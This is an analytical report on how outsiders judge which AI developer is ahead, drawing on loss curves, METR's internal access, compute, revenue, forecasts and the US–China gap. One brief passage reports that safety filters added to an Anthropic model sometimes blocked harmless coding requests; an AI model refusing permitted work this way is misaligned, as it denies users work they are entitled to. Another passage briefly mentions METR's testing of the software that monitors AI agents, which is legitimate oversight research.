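| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 ranks first among these models by loss but third on the index. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes the same gap between GPT-4o and o3 and credits much of it to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's three models with a loss of 0.279 scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The mismatch is even greater over a longer period. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

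Loss is therefore better for forecasting than for ranking. A company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and Kaplan uses it to predict how strong a model will turn out. OpenAI's loss of 0.732 suggests that its next models will have a better base than GPT-6.2 Astra. How strong they become depends on later training, and OpenAI has published no capability score for the internal model with that loss.

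Loss is also easy to manipulate. Larsen and colleagues imagine a developer that trains a model never to use the letter "Z". The model could still be extremely capable, but it would give a probability of zero to any token containing a Z. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. That trick would be obvious, but they expect subtler ones, such as odd ways of splitting text into tokens or training on data that makes prediction worse, and think that even experts might disagree about what counts as cheating. They argue that without auditors who can read the training code and data, everyone has to rely on the companies' good faith. They still support limits on loss as one part of a larger scheme.

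They worry that a company might make its loss look bad to stay under a limit. Kaplan adds that this would cost a company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low loss. A company that wanted to appear to be ahead would instead make its loss look good. It could, for instance, train on more code in the style of its test, and outsiders wouldn't know, because the test is private. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have done this, but both had something to gain from showing strong internal models, and no outsider has recalculated either company's curve.

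Mowshowitz and others called on Google to publish such a curve, but it had not done so by early December. Outsiders therefore don't know even the shape of Google's curve.

### What METR was allowed to see

A few outsiders have seen internal models directly. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own computers. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents.

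METR found that the agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgement. These findings describe the best models of four companies as a group. METR was assessing how dangerous the models were, not ranking the companies.

METR's access has also let it test a company's public claims. For an earlier review of the automated research section in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received an internal review of that report, some internal monitoring results, and details of a staff survey, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the published evidence inadequate to show it. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", a mistake few readers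 of the public report could have caught.

The closest look so far came between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time staff inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

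The main measurement behind this was Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, where scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's scores for its older models may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. METR's estimate doesn't show which explanation is right, but if the second is, public benchmarks understate Anthropic's models compared with its rivals', which would matter a great deal for ranking them.

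The opening line of AP's (2026) report on the finding said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks. Even with that limit, the finding compares Anthropic only with its own past. A company can double its speed and still be slower than a rival, and METR has published no matching estimate for OpenAI or Google.

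### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. According to the report's opening, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

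That reason is plausible, and it means companies will usually be least willing to publish the evidence most useful for judging who leads. It also faintly suggests that Anthropic believes it knows things its competitors don't, though almost any company would say the same about its research. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see what is missing.

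Without METR, outsiders also wouldn't have known how much Anthropic's public wording left out. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was true if Anthropic's central estimate was right, but a reader would probably have assumed a number well below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

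METR has ties to the companies. It took no payment from Anthropic for this work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among those it has worked with, and says these companies have provided access. It can only examine companies that give it access. Its criticism of Anthropic suggests that this dependence hasn't made it timid, but the dependence does affect which companies outsiders learn about, because a developer that refuses access faces no published criticism of its internal evidence.

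### What the White House auditors could establish

More outsiders may soon gain access to AI companies. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies in early December (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December to "monitor model safety", with standards for their controls and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

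These auditors could verify some facts that outsiders now have to take on trust. With access to a company's records, an auditor could confirm that an internal model exists, when its training finished, and therefore how long the company has held it back. An auditor could also recalculate a published loss figure or check that a benchmark score came from the model the company named.

The auditors have been asked only to check safety controls, though. Establishing who leads would require running the same tests on every company's best internal model at about the same date, with permission to publish the results. If each company hires its own auditor, no auditor will see two companies' models side by side. The January standards concern how companies control their models, so they won't create a common measure of capability. Developers outside the accord, including all the Chinese ones, won't have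 auditors under it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have separately committed to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with employee-like access who could test internal models, according to 机器之心. An evaluator embedded in both companies could run the same tests on both companies' models. But the companies would have to let the evaluator publish a comparison, and Anthropic has just removed most of METR's best evidence to avoid helping its competitors.

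## Do computing power, money and expert forecasts show who will lead?

Companies can hide their best models more easily than their data centres, sales and job adverts, so outsiders often judge who will lead by the resources that go into the models. Resources were a poor guide for self-driving cars, where Argo AI, Cruise and Apple's project all had billions of dollars and were still shut down. They could be a better guide for AI, because a developer with more computing power can run more experiments and train larger models.

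### How much computing power each developer uses

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. It measures that power in units of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Developer | Estimate, in H100 chips | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
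| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Only OpenAI has published its electrical capacity over time. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. These figures still need converting into computing power, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt supported roughly 500,000 H100 equivalents in 2023 and 900,000 in 2025. For the other developers, Epoch combines partial power disclosures with financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. Epoch's ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are wide because their parent companies also use chips for other purposes.

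Ranking companies by the chips they own gives a very different order. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, about a quarter of the world's total, while OpenAI and Anthropic own very few and rent from cloud companies. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so its data centres help two of its AI rivals.

At the end of 2025, computing power matched model strength fairly well. OpenAI and Google used the most, and their models had taken turns at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that winter. But by November 2026, the top two models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Estimates of computing power separated the three strongest developers from Meta and SpaceXAI but didn't show the order of those three.

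Some of the match also arises because a good model can lead its developer to acquire more computing power. According to Epoch, Anthropic sought more because demand for its models was growing so fast. The estimates are also late, since Epoch published the December figures the following September.

### What Anthropic said about training compute

Many outsiders rank models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train each one. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. 机器之心 reported that Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said many of the models used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

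The forum writer Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. He worked backwards from the price of using a model and the profit Anthropic probably makes on it to estimate the model's size, and from that how much training it needed. Replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, he halved his estimate from about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing to 25,000 by changing his assumptions about the number format the chips used, how busy they were and how much data the model needed. Several combinations of such assumptions fit the same price, so estimates of this kind can be far off.

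Accurate figures would still give a poor ranking, because developers differ in how much they get from each operation:

effective compute = operations × efficiency of the training method

Nesov thinks that methods Anthropic acquired in 2026 may have tripled this efficiency. If so, a model trained with 10^26 operations by the new methods would equal one trained with 3 × 10^26 by the old ones, and a ranking by operations would wrongly put the second far ahead. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single model, even with no limit on the pace of its research. California's and New York's AI laws use that number to decide which models count as frontier models.

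The word "most" allows for exceptions, though. Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable series, may have used more than 10^26, in which case training compute would still be informative about the very top of the ranking.

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers use huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning, and the final training run is a small part of the total. Epoch calculates that a developer with a million H100s could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

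The computing power available for research is probably a better signal than the computing power used for training, but it is harder to see. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers, which left roughly 870,000 H100s for research. Anthropic would have matched that by using 73% of its smaller fleet for research. A company with fewer users can therefore have as much computing power for research as a bigger rival.

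### Spending and revenue

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Its spending was growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. If its spending rose steadily through the year, OpenAI spent about $13.7 billion in the third quarter, and Anthropic spent nearly three-quarters as much.

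Forecasters can predict the industry's total investment accurately. In February, Epoch projected that the big technology companies would invest $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they invested $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But the total doesn't show which AI developer is ahead, because the companies rent much of the computing power they build to several competing developers.

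Outsiders have relied heavily on leaks for the finances of individual companies. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's costs uses reporting by The Information, including an "optimistic" company projection of a $5.2 billion loss on $4.5 billion of revenue for 2025. Better figures are coming because Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, noted that the company still had many numbers to fill in.

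Companies usually quote revenue at an annualised rate, typically the latest month's sales multiplied by 12. The research firm SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion three months later and more than $60 billion by July 2026, according to 卜, in *SemiAnalysis：Meta AI有望半年内超越谷歌，与OpenAI、Anthropic形成三足鼎立*. Revenue grew far faster than outsiders had expected. Early in the year, Epoch AI had pointed out that tenfold annual growth would carry Anthropic past OpenAI by about mid-2026, but warned that this extrapolation was aggressive because such growth often slows. Tenfold growth would have taken Anthropic to about $28 billion by midsummer, less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure.

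The companies were no better at predicting their own results. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reports that Anthropic reached its revenue target for the end of 2026 eight months early, while OpenAI missed its internal targets for revenue and users.

Revenue is good evidence of who sells the best product, but weaker evidence of who has the strongest model. OpenAI's models topped the ECI throughout the first quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's revenue more than tripled. Much of that growth came from Claude Code, a programming tool that by SemiAnalysis's count accounts for over 7% of the code changes submitted to GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. Customers may have noticed a strength in practical work before it showed up in benchmark scores, or they may have just preferred the tool.

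### Valuation and hiring

A company's valuation depends mostly on its expected revenue, so it adds little evidence beyond revenue. SemiAnalysis valued Anthropic at $6 trillion, assuming its annualised revenue would reach $300 billion by the end of 2027. Traders on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, where people bet on the company's value when it lists, gave a 66% chance to a figure between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. The two estimates are for different dates, but they differ mainly because of different expectations about whether Anthropic's growth will last.

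Investors can also value a company less because of spending that might help it lead. In April 2026, OpenAI's heavy spending on compute was reducing demand for its shares, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), which cited Bloomberg.

Outsiders follow hiring through press reports and job adverts, and Epoch keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings. An advert shows what kind of person a company wants, but not whether anyone good applied.

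Meta gave the clearest test of whether hiring predicts success. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, mainly to recruit its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and his best staff, according to the SemiAnalysis report *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026). Meta also offered top researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and sometimes more than $1 billion. eWEEK's *Meta's Superintelligence Labs Hits First Breakthrough AI Models* counted more than 50 recruits, but also at least eight departures within two months. It concluded that the first new models had justified the investment. That conclusion was premature, because in November 2026 Meta's Muse Wonder was still far behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index.

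### FutureSearch's pick for the end of 2026

*Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, published early that year by the forecasting company FutureSearch, resembles the old leaderboards of self-driving companies. It ranks five developers from 1 to 5 on model quality, data, computing power, talent and the automation of research, then averages the ranks. The last column below replaces FutureSearch's ranking of computing power with the order in Epoch's estimates for December 2025.

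| Developer | Models | Data | Compute | Talent | Research automation | Average | Average with Epoch's compute order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

Google had the best average, but the writer gave more weight to talent and research automation and picked Anthropic as "#1 overall in AI, broadly construed, at the end of 2026", with Google and OpenAI perhaps tied for second. The forecast was about the quality of the companies' AI systems, not their business results.

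The average depended on inputs that outsiders couldn't measure well. FutureSearch placed xAI second in computing power and OpenAI fourth, while Epoch's later estimates put xAI last and OpenAI first. The rankings differ partly because FutureSearch also considered which companies owned their chips and which would build the most. But if the average uses Epoch's order instead, Google's lead disappears and the top three tie.

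FutureSearch's pick of Anthropic over Google also depended on how it weighted the factors, and it didn't publish the weights. Anthropic comes out ahead only if talent and research automation each count more than 1.75 times as much as any other factor. The ratings for both are also similar to the ratings for models, with a rank correlation of 0.8 in each case. Talent is hard to see from outside, so FutureSearch may have partly inferred it from the models, which would count the same evidence more than once.

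Based on evidence from early December, the pick looks right for released models. Fable 5.2 was one of the top two on the ECI, and it completed about twice as many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects as OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. That comparison favours Anthropic, which, according to 机器之心, tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public versions.

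It is unclear who has the strongest system overall, because OpenAI has published no capability score for its best internal model. Google may also be a contender, since its new Gemini 4 Carbon topped the Artificial Analysis index in late October. "Broadly construed" could also include images and video, where FutureSearch itself considered Google dominant.

Even if Anthropic is ahead on 31 December, one correct pick would be weak evidence for the method, because a random choice among the three obvious candidates would be right a third of the time. FutureSearch reasoned that Anthropic's coding tools would speed up the company's research, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is consistent with that. But OpenAI's researchers also turned to coding agents, and by October 2026 the value of their use was doubling roughly every month, according to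 Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Heavier use doesn't necessarily speed up research, so the usage figures don't show which company gained more.

### SemiAnalysis on Meta and Google

On 9 July 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote that Meta could pass Google in frontier AI capability within six months, or by about 9 January 2027. According to 卜, SemiAnalysis also expected Meta to overtake OpenAI and Anthropic in total computing power by the end of the year, and thought Google might permanently drop out of the top group if Meta kept spending at the same rate.

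SemiAnalysis based its case for Meta on the company's resources. Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and to bring 7 gigawatts of capacity into use, several times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. It had also moved 3,000 engineers to building practice environments for reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis argued that Meta's rate of improvement mattered more than its current benchmark scores.

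That day Meta's shares rose about 4% and Alphabet's fell about 1%. The forecast may have contributed, but Meta also released Muse Spark 1.1 that day, claiming it surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*).

The forecast still looked reasonable in August. Google's best entry on a coding leaderboard was 16th, and Google had delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because it was missing internal performance targets, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). In October Google released Gemini 4 Argon, and about two weeks later it announced Carbon, which Mowshowitz called a large leap over Argon. Carbon ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index, which almost certainly put Google well above Muse Wonder.

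So Meta had not passed Google by early December, and it has about five weeks left. Meta could still succeed. Muse Wonder's score of 44 on that index doesn't cover Muse Wonder Full, which Meta introduced alongside it, and Google's customers couldn't yet use Carbon when it took first place. The prediction about computing power will take longer to check. Outsiders can count Meta's data centres, but they also have to work out how much of that capacity goes to its AI lab rather than its other businesses.

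SemiAnalysis was right that the rate of improvement matters, but its forecast assumed that Google's rate would stay low. Outsiders have no good way to predict a change like Google's, because it depends on models the company hasn't released. The forecast is also hard to score because SemiAnalysis wrote only that Meta "could" overtake Google, which may have been true even if Meta never did.

### What prediction markets on the "best AI model" forecast

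On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, usually $1, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. Traders lose money when they are wrong. Every contract has a date and a rule for settling it, so these forecasts are much easier to score than an analyst's.

Traders on the exchange Kalshi can bet on which company will have the top coding model at the end of 2026. According to 商傳媒, the bets will be settled by the "Coding Average" column on the website LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December, and later corrections to the table won't count. In late August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 83.94. Traders were bidding nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, while a panel of eight gave Anthropic a 35% chance and OpenAI 36.7%.

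The traders and the panel were forecasting the same table. Seven of the eight panellists thought the most likely thing to change the result was OpenAI releasing a GPT-5.6 model under Codex, its programming brand. Whether that happens depends largely on the company's release plans. OpenAI could have a much stronger coding model on 31 December, but a contract on OpenAI would still pay nothing if that model were unreleased.

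Other features of the rule make the table a less accurate measure of capability. Anthropic had added safety filters to Fable 5 before putting it back on sale in July, and these sometimes blocked harmless coding requests, so the score probably reflected the filters as well as the model. Fifth-placed Abacus.AI had adapted a model built by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Kalshi offered no contract on Abacus.AI, and if an unlisted company like it came first, all nine contracts would pay nothing. The panel gave that outcome a 9.5% chance.

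A company can have almost no chance of having the best model in a given month and still be among the strongest developers, but people often read the prices as a judgement of the companies themselves. In mid-October, Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model that month, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1%. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) described these odds as the market's judgement of each company's strength in developing AI. Within weeks, OpenAI had one of the top two models on the ECI.

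In July, Polymarket traders overwhelmingly backed Anthropic as the AI leader for 2026, according to OnlineCasinoReports' *Prediction Markets Back Anthropic to Keep the AI Crown in 2026*. That doesn't contradict Google's 70% in October, because the bets covered different periods.

FutureSearch's forecast is about the quality of a company's AI systems, "broadly construed". That is close to what people mean by being ahead, but people could argue about the result for months. Kalshi can settle its contract in minutes by reading a table, but if OpenAI released the world's best coding model at noon on 31 December, the release would be two hours too late to count.

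## How far ahead of Chinese developers are American ones?

In 2026 the best-supported estimates put the strongest released Chinese model four to eight months behind the strongest released American one. Other estimates range from a few weeks to nine months, and some people give the gap as a percentage instead. The estimates differ mostly because people measure the gap in different ways, though the gap also changes with every big release.

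### The competing estimates

Epoch AI has one of the longest records of the gap. Every model that has topped its capability index (ECI) since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, used Arena's blind votes to compare American and Chinese models. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503 and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. Stanford described that gap of 39 points, or 2.7%, as "effectively closed".

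The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Beijing company's model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. On cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

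On 16 July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) noted that K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, slightly behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios (2026) went further with the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 calculated that K3 was less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but about five months behind on a preliminary ECI score.

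News outlets have also reported the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October.

The newest figures look worse for China. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot introduced on 23 October, scored 46 or 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. That gap may have been accurate in October, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November, so Kimi K3.1 Pro now trails the best American model by 18 or 19 points. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) suggested that the lag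 could grow to nine months.

| Date | Estimate by | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| March 2026 | Stanford HAI | Arena votes | 39 points (2.7%) |
| May 2026 | CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks, two of them held out | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | A similar set of benchmarks | About 6 months; 4 in cybersecurity |
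| July 2026 | scaling01, on Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01, on Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| November 2026 | EconoTimes' score for Kimi K3.1 Pro, against Fable 5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 18 to 19 points |

### How a score gap becomes a number of months

To turn a gap in scores into a lag, divide it by the speed at which the leader's score rises:

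lag in months = score gap ÷ points the frontier gains per month

In Stanford's figures, the top American score on Arena rose from 1,405 points in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, the 39-point gap that Stanford called effectively closed amounts to a lag of about 5.2 months, not much shorter than Epoch's seven-month average.

Expressing the gap between Arena ratings as a percentage is misleading because only the differences between ratings matter. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction. The gap would still be 39 points, but the percentage would fall from 2.7% to 1.6%. A fall from 6% to 3% on some index may therefore reflect real progress, but it doesn't mean that the lag in time has halved.

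The division assumes steady progress, but progress comes in jumps as new models are released. Scaling01 avoids this by finding the American models that score just above and just below the Chinese one and counting the months since each came out, which gives a range. A smooth trend line can also be fitted through each country's best models. For Kimi K3 on the ECI, the trend lines gave a gap of about six months, compared with four to five using neighbouring models.

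These methods all measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. Another approach is to estimate how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. Scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. This forecast is less certain because it depends on Chinese progress continuing at the same rate.

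### Why the answers differ

The choice of tests matters most. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out within weeks of each other, show how much:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics for schools | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix bugs in real software | 81% | 74% |
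| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, private | Rewrite a program in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hard security challenges | 71% | about 32% |

Taken alone, the first three tests suggest that DeepSeek had nearly caught up, but the last three show a wide gap. Training on public questions could explain part of the difference, since DeepSeek couldn't have trained on PortBench. But the security challenges are public, and DeepSeek did badly on them too. The mathematics test is also too easy to separate the two models.

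In DeepSeek's own report, V4 looked about as capable as models released two months earlier. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI has an interest in the result, because the government has asked it to help secure American leadership in AI, according to NIST, its parent agency. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on one public benchmark to check its setup. When it tested GLM-5.2, it also used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the model's mathematics scores. Outsiders can't repeat the PortBench result, though, because CAISI keeps the test private.

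Kimi K3 is similarly uneven. Moonshot published its results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 noticed that 24 of the 35 tested either vision or agent work, and none tested cybersecurity, long documents or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Epoch found that K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested K3 and found it significantly below the best recent models on cybersecurity (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

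Chinese models compare better when price and speed are taken into account. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it judged closest in ability and price. V4 Pro was slightly more capable, and it cost less on five of seven benchmarks, though it cost 41% more on one. A company with a fixed budget could reasonably say there was no gap. But a cheaper model doesn't help someone whose task only the strongest model can do.

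Another cause of disagreement is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has reported several times that Chinese developers tried to do this with its models. If distillation helped a lot, the measured lag is real but depends on American companies letting people use their best models. Outsiders don't know how much it helped. The analyst Scaling01 found that some Chinese developers had improved their scores faster than American ones since about autumn 2025, despite having less computing power, and suggested distillation as one reason. Scaling01 also acknowledged that following is easier than leading, and that picking the two fastest Chinese developers would produce the same pattern.

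The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation may also explain why K3 is uneven. American models refuse many requests to write attacks on software, so a developer copying their answers would get fewer useful examples of that skill than of web design.

### Open-weight is not the same as Chinese

People often treat the lag of open-weight models as if it were China's. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) wrote for Epoch AI in May that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was three months.

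Chinese models and open-weight models are overlapping groups. OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models, and some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, are closed. But the strongest open-weight models have recently been Chinese. On 20 April 2026 Alibaba released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max and Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI scored Kimi slightly higher, at 151.60 against 150.16. So the difference between the four-month and seven-month estimates probably has less to do with openness than with the period covered, since the seven-month average goes back to 2023.

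Four months may also be an underestimate. Edwards and Emberson put the average score gap at 8 points, and the frontier has been gaining 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months. The four-month and seven-month estimates come from the same data, so changing how the months are counted nearly doubles the answer.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* for SemiAnalysis, found that open models have caught up twice as fast in each new era of AI as in the one before. They divided the history into early scaling, reasoning and agents, and measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. The trend rests on only three numbers, one for each era. Even after matching an era's first closed model, open models usually trail the best closed model of the day.

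### What outsiders made of DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, then little known in the West, released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step before answering. OpenAI had released the full version of o1, its own model of this kind, only a month before. According to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition against o1's 79.2%, and 97.3% on a set of 500 mathematics problems against o1's 96.4%. The lead on the 500 problems was four or five questions.

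R1 was slightly behind on other tests. In February it was 5 points below o1 on Arena, or about three weeks of progress at the rate above. Epoch gave it 139.3 on the ECI, between OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024 and o1 from December. That puts it one to four months behind, most likely about three.

Most of the excitement was about cost. DeepSeek had put the final training run for V3, the model it built R1 on, at about $5.6 million. Many people repeated this as the price of matching OpenAI, though it left out earlier research and experiments. Epoch's estimates support the claim that DeepSeek was efficient. They put the training of R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4. Anthropic used roughly eight times as many operations for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as DeepSeek used for R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out five weeks after R1 and scored only 2.3 points higher.

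Investors worried that cheaper training would undermine the business of American AI companies, and large American technology stocks temporarily lost more than $1 trillion in value. Investors were right that a Chinese company had come close to the frontier, and broadly right that it had done so with little computing power. If they also concluded that American companies would need fewer chips, they were wrong, since Anthropic and OpenAI went on to spend far more on computing power.

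DeepSeek also fell further behind. In Epoch's scores, it was about 3 points behind the best American model in January 2025, 5 when it updated R1 in May, and 7 when it released V3.2 in December. Cloutier and colleagues now say that no one used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely too strong, but they have a point when they contrast R1 with Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which they think can do many of the programming tasks Anthropic earns its money from. By their account, R1 was less useful than those two models, though outsiders took more notice of it.

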